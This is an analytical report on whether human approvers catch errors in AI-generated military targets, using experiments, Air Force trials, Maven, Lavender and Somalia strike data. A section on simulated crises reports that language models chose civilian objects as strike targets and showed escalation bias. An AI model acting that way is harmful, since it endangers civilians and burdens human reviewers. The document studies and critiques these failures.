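An analyst who can archive a nomination, or a commander who can delete it from the list, will do so only if they notice that it is wrong. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how often people notice by giving them advice that is sometimes false and counting how often it changes their answers. Because the good and bad advice is randomly assigned, these experiments can show that the advice caused the change. Their weakness is that most participants have been civilians or cadets deciding alone in a simulation, not commanders in a real headquarters with authority over a strike.

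### Spotting a wrong identification

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version in *International Studies Quarterly*, 2024) reports the largest experiment, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The recommendations were right half the time. The instructions described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

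Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 per cent with more background, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate what they know.

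The curve shows who follows an AI's advice but not who misses its mistakes, because it counts a changed answer the same whether the advice was right or wrong. Following the advice was often sensible, since participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. This time they separated good advice from bad and limited the analysis to the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide to wing and tail shapes.

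When the AI was wrong, cadets changed their answer to match it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The paper also gives lower rates, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, for this kind of mistake as a share of all rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

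The cadets seemed no better than the civilians at accepting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected it in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion, the tendency to discard a machine's output in favour of one's own judgment. The figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who then had no reason to change his answer. Including those rounds would make both groups look more distrustful than they were. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and had AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, which gives about 519 rounds with advice, and the paper's comparison uses 516.

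The result is encouraging about future officers, but it does not show that West Point's training made the difference. Cadets may already differ from other young people when they enrol, and the civilians took the test three years earlier, in 2022. The experiment also measured only one kind of mistake, acting on false advice. It could not measure failures to act when the machine gives no warning, as when a commander sees no alert about a clinic and does not ask.

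Half the advice in the experiment was wrong, which may have kept participants alert. A headquarters would expect its software to be far more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A commander whose system has been right for a month may be less careful than these cadets were.

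### Simulated strikes on enemies and civilians

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

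The first experiment had 135 participants from a university, and the second had 423 online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. In the first experiment, accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent for initial answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance.

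People changed their answers mostly when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who changed had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, against 66 for those who did not. They were also less willing to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". The robot's appearance made little difference. When the machine gave its opinion only in a text box, which is closest to what an operator sees on a screen, people still changed 65.1 per cent of the answers it disputed.

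Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests with military personnel. A targeting officer has a target folder, colleagues and usually more than one image. He may also learn over time that a system is unreliable, whereas the participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

### Why the rates differ

The two studies' results differ partly because they counted different rounds. Holbrook and colleagues counted only those in which the machine disagreed with the person. The West Point estimates cover every round with wrong advice, including those in which the participant had already made the same mistake. During practice, cadets scored 77 per cent and the matched civilians 52 per cent. If first answers in the test were as accurate as during practice, wrong advice overturned a correct answer about 11 per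 cent of the time for cadets and 35 per cent for civilians. The true rates may be higher, because practice was easier than the test.

The rest of the gap probably reflects whether participants could check the advice. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could find the answer by comparing the shapes with the guide. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol that had vanished. Time pressure does not explain the difference, because Holbrook's participants could look at the last image for as long as they liked, while those in the aircraft task had ten seconds at most.

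This suggests that an approver is more likely to catch a model error than a source-data error. An analyst who doubts that four vehicles are rocket launchers can look at the picture. But if an entry lists a building as a depot, the screen may show nothing that contradicts it, and he has to look elsewhere for evidence.

Neither of Holbrook's experiments included a human adviser, so they cannot show that people defer more to a machine than to a colleague. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 62 US military cadets. For three months, 41 cadets worked with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one in command exercises that included validating targets. Each cadet then chose among five ways to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. The assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians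 to save all the soldiers.

Just under half the cadets changed their answer after this advice: 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. The assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. The dilemma had no right answer, so the study measured influence rather than the ability to catch a mistake. No control group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer simply because they were asked again. The robot swayed the cadets about as much as a person did. An officer's deference to Maven may therefore come as much from an ordinary willingness to take advice as from any special trust in machines.

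### The Air Force's DASH trials

Planning a strike is a different task from identifying an aircraft, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. The most detailed public figures on planning come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each trial, software developers from industry and an Air Force squadron had a week or two to build tools. The Air Force then compared the results with the work of serving battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during operations.

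The Air Force ran the trials in Las Vegas, and its own public affairs staff wrote the official accounts. The first account, Henley's (2025) *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, quotes the colonel who led the effort as saying that machine support can "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality". CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* dates that trial to April 2025. The main figures for it come from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics. The main figures for the next two trials come from Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* and *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

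| Trial | Speed | Number of options | Quality, as the Air Force judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Teams with the tools decided seven times faster | Software produced three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH-2, 2025 | Software answered in under ten seconds | 30 times as many as human-only teams | "On par" with humans; one tool's recommendations were 70 per cent valid |
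| DASH-3, September 2025 | Software took under a minute, people about 19 minutes | More than people produced; no figure | Best tool 97 per cent viable and tactically valid, people 48 per cent |

Major General Robert Claude gave a less favourable account of DASH-2, in which the tools matched weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports him saying that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff produced three in about 16 minutes. But not all the software's plans would have worked, and the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in certain weather. Subtle errors matter for approval because they take more expertise to find. His account is still consistent with the claim that machines and people were equally accurate, since people make mistakes too.

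The volume of output makes the reviewer's job harder. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be flawed, and even at 97 per cent there would be 180. Nobody would read them all, since doing so in an hour would allow 0.6 seconds for each. The software would have to pick a few for the commander, who would depend on how it chose them.

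The DASH-3 comparison between 97 and 48 per cent favours the machines because it sets the best of several tools against the whole output of the human participants. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, gave further caveats in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The organisers deliberately took participants outside their normal training, put them under stress and gave them an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of the usual data, and the makers of the winning tool had reformatted the whole briefing package so that their software could read it. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

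The simulation could not fully include weather, so in DASH-3 people entered effects such as airfield closures by hand. Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH-2 concerned sensors and weather, so the 97 per cent figure is weak evidence that developers had fixed that kind of mistake.

The Air Force judged which DASH-3 plans were viable. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense names the judges or describes their criteria, and it is unclear whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. The service had a stake in the programme because it was running it, although Ohlund's openness about the caveats counts in the Air Force's favour.

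Claude's answer to the flawed plans was to keep a human in the loop to check that they were viable. The published results do not appear to show how many flawed plans the operators accepted, so the trials did not establish that this safeguard works. In DASH-3, people's own plans were valid only 48 per cent of the time, so they might struggle to judge a machine's plan for the same unfamiliar problem, although finding a fault can be easier than writing a plan. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and said that this had increased her trust in the system. Her trust may have been well placed, but the trial did not test whether she could find what was wrong or missing in those solutions.

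The Air Force continued the series in 2026 with a larger event called MASH. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the service again observed faster decisions. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) adds that air battle managers prepare information for space and cyber operations but have no authority to carry them out. For these operations, the trials test the staff who prepare an option rather than the person who can approve it. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Executive Gov) describes a later sprint that collected data on operators' workload. The organisers designed the series so that successful tools can move to classified networks.

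### Language models in simulated crises

How often an approver must catch a mistake also depends on which model the software uses. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. The models played the parties to a conflict over several turns and chose their actions, including what to strike. Drinkall counted strikes on civilian objects and scored strikes for simulated harm to non-combatants.

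All three models chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a tester who stopped after the first few turns would have underestimated the harm.

Drinkall does not claim that these results predict the behaviour of versions adapted for military use. The simulations had no human approver, and they asked the models to run a conflict, which is a much broader task than summarising a target folder. They also did not include Claude, the model that the Pentagon used in Maven. The makers of all three models have since released successors, so the rates are a poor guide to how a model installed in a headquarters today would behave.

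For other models, Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which leading language models showed a pronounced bias towards escalation when time was short. They do not name the models, and escalation is a different measure from attacks on civilian objects. It is not known whether newer models would do better on Drinkall's test.

The difference between models matters more than any single rate. Drinkall argues that choosing a model also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. On that view, a program office that replaces one language model with another affects how many bad recommendations reach the commander, even though the office approves no strikes.

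### Remedies for over-reliance

The main evidence for training is that West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. But participants were not randomly assigned to military training, and the study could not separate the effect of AI courses from that of military discipline or selection. In the same study, people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The nine-country survey did find a link between AI background and reliance. The two findings may differ because the survey counted every change of answer, good or bad, and included people of all ages and levels of education. The cadets and their matched civilians were all young and had all attended university, which left less variation to detect.

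In the survey, familiarity with AI had a particularly strong effect on the estimated rate of switching, which rose from 19 per cent among the least familiar to a peak of 29 per cent, then fell to 22 per cent among the most familiar. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short course, like the eight-hour one on the interface that the Army planned for Maven, could do some harm by moving them from the least familiar group to the group that switched most. This is speculative, because the survey compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

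Statements about an adviser's reliability had mixed effects. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the instructions called the adviser extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when the instructions said it was still being tested. The two rates were almost the same for the matched civilians, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The paper's overall switching rates differ between its text and its tables, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact levels. In the full nine-country sample, the more favourable description raised switching after AI advice by less than two percentage points.

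In the experiment, the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other, so the label could not help cadets catch mistakes, although it was reasonable for them to trust a tested system more. None of these studies tried showing operators a percentage beside each detection, which differs from a general statement about testing. Such a score would help only if it were lower when the model was wrong, which is not guaranteed with classifiers.

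The evidence on explanations is second-hand, from a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite. The review found that the best designs prompt users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A sentence such as "four launchers detected in the yard" might reassure a tired officer but give him nothing to check. Showing him the image and the date of the database entry would at least let him check the claim himself.

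An experiment on planning healthy meals, a task far removed from war, gives some support for forced delay. In that experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues, measures that made people think more analytically reduced their overtrust in AI. Holbrook and colleagues cite it and suggest, but did not test, two such measures for life-and-death decisions: showing the advice only after a period of deliberation, or only on request.

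Participants in both the strike and the aircraft experiments had to give their own answer before they received any advice, yet many of Holbrook's participants still abandoned theirs. Maven often marks and ranks a target before its users have formed a view, so these experiments may underestimate how far a recommendation shapes an approver's judgment. Asking analysts to label an image before they see the model's label would be a fairer test of delaying the recommendation, but it would reduce the speed for which armed forces buy the software.

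None of these studies tested a second reviewer. The nearest evidence comes from Tossell and colleagues, whose cadets readily changed their minds again when they heard the opposite advice. A dissenting colleague might likewise prompt an approver to reconsider a bad nomination, but could also talk the approver out of a sound decision. The comparison is also imperfect because both pieces of advice in the experiment came from the same assistant.

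Rosen and Anderson-Samways would require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. That would create more chances to catch a mistake if each reviewer looked at information the previous one had not. The later reviewers in the depot example missed the clinic because they all relied on the same record.

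## What observation of exercises and wars shows

Experimenters know the right answer to every question, so they can count how often participants accept a wrong one. Wartime headquarters have no list of right answers to check decisions against, and armed forces rarely publish how many recommendations their officers rejected. Observation in service does have the advantage of covering people with real authority over a strike. The public evidence consists of a few personal accounts and several counts of targets in different units.

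### The XVIII Airborne Corps

The best-known figure about Maven in service compares a staff of 20 in the XVIII Airborne Corps with one of 2,000 in 2003, so it does not depend on what counts as a target. It comes from a 2024 analysis by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Both institutions are outside the Army, although their researchers presumably relied on the corps for the staff numbers.

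The corps first tried Maven in August 2020. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan described that test as showing "the art of the possible", but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that it did not go especially well. By 2022 the software had become central to the corps' targeting, after operators and software engineers had worked on it together, so the 20 people belonged to a unit that had helped shape the product. A headquarters that had just received Maven and given its staff an eight-hour course might need more people, or make more mistakes with the same number. The staff of 2003 was also running an invasion, while the corps developed its methods in exercises, where a wrong target kills no one.

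Neither number shows how many of the staff could approve a target. If five officers could do so in both years and the number of targets stayed the same, each officer would have as much time per target as before, but fewer people would have looked at the target first. If the headquarters used the spare capacity to handle more targets, each officer would also have less time per target. But a large staff does not guarantee accuracy. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and that a US aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, both before Project Maven began.

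Maven's founders also wanted to change who sees the intelligence first. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven day to day, was an intelligence officer who had been frustrated by poor record-keeping in Iraq and Afghanistan. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson says that he put much of his effort into bypassing the intelligence side and delivering AI straight to operations. This saves time, but it may also remove an analyst who would have asked how old a record was.

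### Manson's targeter and the 5,000 targets

Manson covers the US military for Bloomberg and published a book on Project Maven in 2026. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports her account that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models, including Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. The article does not specify who counted or what "process" covers. "Could" suggests that the figures describe capacity rather than the number of targets officers processed on a given day.

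A language model works on text, so it could summarise reports and fill in target folders much faster, but it would not find five times as many vehicles in the same photographs. The extra 4,000 may therefore be targets ready for a person to review, with no matching rise in approvals. Another official figure, Vice Admiral Whitworth's 1,000 recommendations an hour, is hard to reconcile with Manson's. It would come to 24,000 in a full day, nearly five times her higher number. Either the system cannot keep up that hourly rate, or the two were counting different things.

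Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to like it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little indication of why the machine had flagged them. This is the closest public account of what approving targets feels like for a user. It is more believable because he liked the system and so probably did not tell the story to discredit it.

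His clicks may not have approved strikes, since the three clicks in Stanley's demonstration only nominated a target. The account also omits how many targets he accepted, how many were wrong, and whether he was in an exercise. A competent user of a very reliable system would also click "accept" most of the time. His commander should worry instead that he had little to check the output against, since laboratory participants gave up correct answers most readily when they could not verify the machine's advice.

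Manson had good access, but mostly to people who had built or used the system. The corps gave her an unclassified demonstration in about 2023, and Cukor spoke to her every Friday for a year. She concludes that the process behind the commander's decision now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. One targeter's experience supports her view but does not show how common the problem is.

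### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and US Central Command said its forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A missile destroyed a school in Minab that day. Somebody must have approved each target that US forces attacked, either individually or as part of a list.

If one person had approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, that person would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten people working in parallel for the full 24 hours would have had about 14 minutes per target. Staffing ten desks day and night would take 20 people on 12-hour shifts.

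The table also applies the calculation to Manson's figure of 5,000 and to the later average of roughly 300 targets a day. She told Hendrix in April that Central Command's total had reached about 12,000 targets, and the average spreads that total over some 40 days.

| Targets per day | One approver | Ten approvers | Fifty approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.8 minutes each | 48 minutes each | 4 hours each |
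| 1,000 | 86 seconds each | 14 minutes each | 72 minutes each |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds each | 2.9 minutes each | 14 minutes each |

The number of approvers is not public. Many of the first day's targets may also have come from folders that staff had prepared long before the war. In that case, a lawyer and an analyst could have spent days on a bunker that the commander then approved in a moment as one line on a list. The arithmetic alone therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the time anyone spent on a target.

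Other evidence suggests that the software did not supply every target on the first day. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven generated "hundreds" of strike coordinates that day and, citing The Washington Post, that this enabled US forces to hit more than 1,000 targets. If both numbers are right, some coordinates probably came from elsewhere. Manson, who has separately reported that Central Command was using Maven with Claude, told Hendrix that the pace "doesn't have to be because of AI".

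The later average of 300 a day may include the harder decisions, although the pace looks more comfortable. Once a force has attacked the targets it prepared in peacetime, it relies more on those it finds during the fighting, which have less information in their folders and leave less time before they move. Fourteen minutes could be ample for a known missile base but far too little for a lorry that a drone spotted ten minutes ago.

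Central Command has said that AI tools cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. Whether this harms approval depends on how headquarters uses the saved time. If a search for recent imagery takes ten seconds instead of an hour, an officer could spend the rest of that hour looking at the imagery, or headquarters could give him 40 more targets. Officials have published the time saved but not how headquarters used it. The Pentagon could settle much of this question by publishing the number of approvers, the share of targets that staff had prepared before the war, and the time from opening each target folder to approving it.

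### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

The most specific claim about how long a person takes to approve a machine's output concerns Israel. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* names four systems that Israeli forces have reportedly used in Gaza: Habsora (in English, the Gospel), Lavender, Fire Factory and Where's Daddy. Together, they search intelligence data for possible targets and suggest which munitions to use and when to strike. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marks people.

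Arab News also repeats a report that output rose from about 50 targets a year without the software to a peak of 100 a day with it. The figures come from a 2023 interview with Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, who was describing the 11-day war of May 2021. He added that Israeli forces attacked about half of the targets, so his figure counts proposed targets, whereas Central Command's 1,000 were places it had hit. The reported increase also compares a normal year with the busiest days of a short war, which may exaggerate the software's effect.

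The review times come from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who published an investigation of Lavender in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him anonymously that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure that the person was a man. According to these accounts, the brief check applied to supposed junior militants, and the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

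At 20 seconds each, officers could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, so ten officers could do it in under three working days. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. Checking a target's sex would catch an error only if Lavender had marked a woman. It would miss a man wrongly marked because he shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. The limited check is therefore a more serious fault than the 20 seconds spent on it, since even ten minutes would not have helped an officer who checked only the target's sex.

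The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said the result is not a list of people its forces may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

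These two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. A database that cross-references phone records and contacts could also rank people by how closely they resemble known militants, and an army could call the result information rather than identification. The real disagreement is over whether officers examined each person independently or treated the machine's mark as enough. The military described the procedure it requires, and Abraham's sources described what they say they did. Officers can ignore a written requirement, so its existence doesn't disprove the sources' account, but the testimony of six anonymous officers can't establish what the whole army did.

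The military has been more open about the Gospel. In November 2023 it said on its website that the system quickly produces recommendations for a human researcher, and that the goal is a complete match between its recommendation and the researcher's identification. A high rate of agreement could mean either that the software is accurate or that the researchers have stopped questioning it, so the measure is useless unless someone else checks whether the identifications were correct.

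No approval log or independent audit of either system appears to be public. It is unclear how many officers worked the way Abraham's source described, for how many weeks, and whether other staff had already checked the same names. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, an academic review of the American, Ukrainian and Israeli cases, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) warn that without privileged access it is hard to tell what part such software played in a particular use of force. They treat the published information as a sign of trends. The reports about Lavender therefore show, based on accounts from people who say they gave approvals, that approval can become a formality, but they do not provide a reliable estimate of how often it does.

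### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the results of strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven's image-recognition models arrived, using records from Airwars, a nonprofit that tracks civilian harm from military action. According to Manson's reporting, US special forces at Baledogle airbase received the models in December 2017. The models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. This early Maven software finds objects in video and is not the platform that headquarters use today.

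The deaths per strike and the changes in the table were calculated by division. The other numbers come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the analysis.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
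| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 32 per cent higher |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | higher |

Most of the 54 additional deaths follow from the additional strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven to one in five, but this could be chance because one in seven of the earlier 64 strikes is only about nine.

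Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that the introduction of AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi does not claim that AI caused the deaths, although the headline of the version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), suggests it. Shabibi acknowledges that there were other influences and that isolating AI's role is nearly impossible, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

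The most important of those influences is a change in strike policy. In 2017, three months into his first term, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Previously, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, the target also had to pose a threat to the United States, but the new rules let US Africa Command (AFRICOM) attack anyone it deemed a member of the militant group al-Shabaab. Fewer agencies had to vet an attack. Bot Mutiny adds that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and that the military relied more on private contractors.

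Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more civilian deaths without AI, and the timing supports this explanation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) reports that AFRICOM counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, and quotes Amnesty International as saying that US strikes in Somalia had tripled since 2016. Together these figures imply that there were about 16 strikes in 2016 and that the number doubled in 2017, with nearly all of the increase coming before Maven arrived in December.

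The policy change also falls within Shabibi's "before" period, so roughly the last eight months of that period were under the looser rules. A fairer test would compare those months, which had the new rules but not Maven, with the two years that followed. This would separate the software's effect from the policy's, but it would include so few strikes that even a large effect might be indistinguishable from chance.

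The records are contested. *Appendix A* (2023), a data annex on the website of UCLA's Promise Institute, explains that Airwars combines US and Somali news reports, US military statements, the work of other investigators, official replies to information requests, and Somali posts on Twitter. From this material, the annex counts 329 likely US air strikes against al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda. AFRICOM had claimed 245 of them, and outside sources attribute the other 84 to the US.

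The disagreement over deaths is far wider. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths from US actions since 2007 at 91 to 167, while US forces have confirmed five. AFRICOM argued in 2019 that al-Shabaab gains from allegations of civilian deaths and has coerced local people into making false ones. False claims could inflate the totals, but they would distort a before-and-after comparison only if they became more or less common after 2017. Better news coverage after 2017 would also distort it, because monitors would record deaths they would have missed before.

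Airwars' numbers also differ between publications. Shabibi's two periods add up to at least 104 deaths in four years, while the archived page gives a minimum of 91 over almost 19 years. The archived estimate includes only incidents that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars rated the reporting as fair. The November analysis must therefore use a broader standard or revised records. This need not affect the comparison between the two periods if the same standard applies to both, but the 79 deaths are not comparable with the older totals.

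People watching video also made fatal mistakes in Somalia. In April 2018 a US drone killed a woman and her four-year-old daughter in a pickup truck. The task force had logged every person who got into the vehicle, but mistook the two for one adult man. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that military investigators described some of the staff as inexperienced and found that the staff had followed standard procedures. Maven was in the country by then, but there appears to be no public evidence that it played a part in this strike. If it did not, a comparison of deaths before and after Maven's arrival would still count these two in the "after" period, even though the software did not contribute to them.

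Records of which air strikes used AI may not exist. A US military spokesperson said in March 2026 that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes, according to Airwars (2026). If that is true, the Pentagon cannot compare strikes with and without AI, and officials who credit the software with fewer civilian deaths lack the records to prove it.

### Accuracy and speed

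Officials and suppliers make that claim in general terms. Admiral Cooper has said that AI tools let commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". A Palantir spokesperson, asked about Somalia, called Maven critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but neither the spokesperson nor Cooper gave an error rate.

The public error rates are for object recognition. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first Maven models detected objects in new terrain with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and at times less than 10 per cent. The models had been trained on footage from Somalia, so those figures may not apply there. Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60 per cent of the time. The software may well have improved, but the figures probably come from different tests, so the difference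 between them does not measure the improvement.

An accuracy of 60 per cent can mean that a model misses four vehicles in ten or that it mislabels them. If it misses them, nobody sees a nomination and an opportunity is lost. If it mislabels them, the approver has to catch the mistakes on screen. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. He was describing missed targets, which do not endanger civilians the way false ones do.

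An official's claim that each strike has become safer for civilians and a monitor's complaint that more civilians are dying can both be true. If better software halved the number of civilians killed per strike but also let a force carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. In Somalia, though, even the minimum number of deaths per strike rose, so the records there do not support the claim that each strike became safer, whatever caused the rise.

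At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI may select targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing was held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body that can take evidence but cannot pass bills. The accounts of Manson's targeter and Abraham's officers support the warning. Central Command's count of 1,000 targets is more striking but much weaker evidence, because it is compatible with both careful and careless review.

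War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* goes further and argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present standard of human oversight while targeting at machine speed. It proposes that they redesign oversight and that, before fully integrating the software, allied governments agree which judgments must stay with humans. The claim about oversight is too strong for targets that staff prepare months ahead, because a commander can take as long as he likes to review them. It is more convincing for targets that appear during the fighting, because they may move while they are being checked. The proposed agreement would come late for the United States, where every combatant command already holds Maven licences.

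## What investigations of mistaken strikes found

An investigation of a mistaken strike traces the mistake back through the documents and people behind it, so it can show whether officers checked that target properly. Counts of targets per day cannot show this. Investigators see only the strikes that went wrong, so they cannot tell how often the same procedure produced a correct result. Another limitation is that armed forces usually investigate themselves. The main case is the missile strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. US staff had used Maven to prepare that day's targets. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but does not appear to have published its findings.

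### The sources on Minab

Bloomberg published the fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry in September 2026, based on interviews with officials who were directly involved and spoke anonymously. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* is one of the most detailed summaries in another outlet. The Straits Times ran Bloomberg's October follow-up as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The officials knew the evidence, but they chose what to disclose, and outsiders cannot compare their account with the text of the inquiry.

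A separate fact-finding mission on Iran, set up by the UN Human Rights Council, also reported in September. According to the Hindustan Times, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in Lamerd, where another strike killed 22 people. The mission is not a court, and its 18-page report is not legally binding. Its investigators could establish what the school looked like and what hit it, but they presumably had no access to US target folders, so the report is weaker evidence about the officers' reasoning than about the building.

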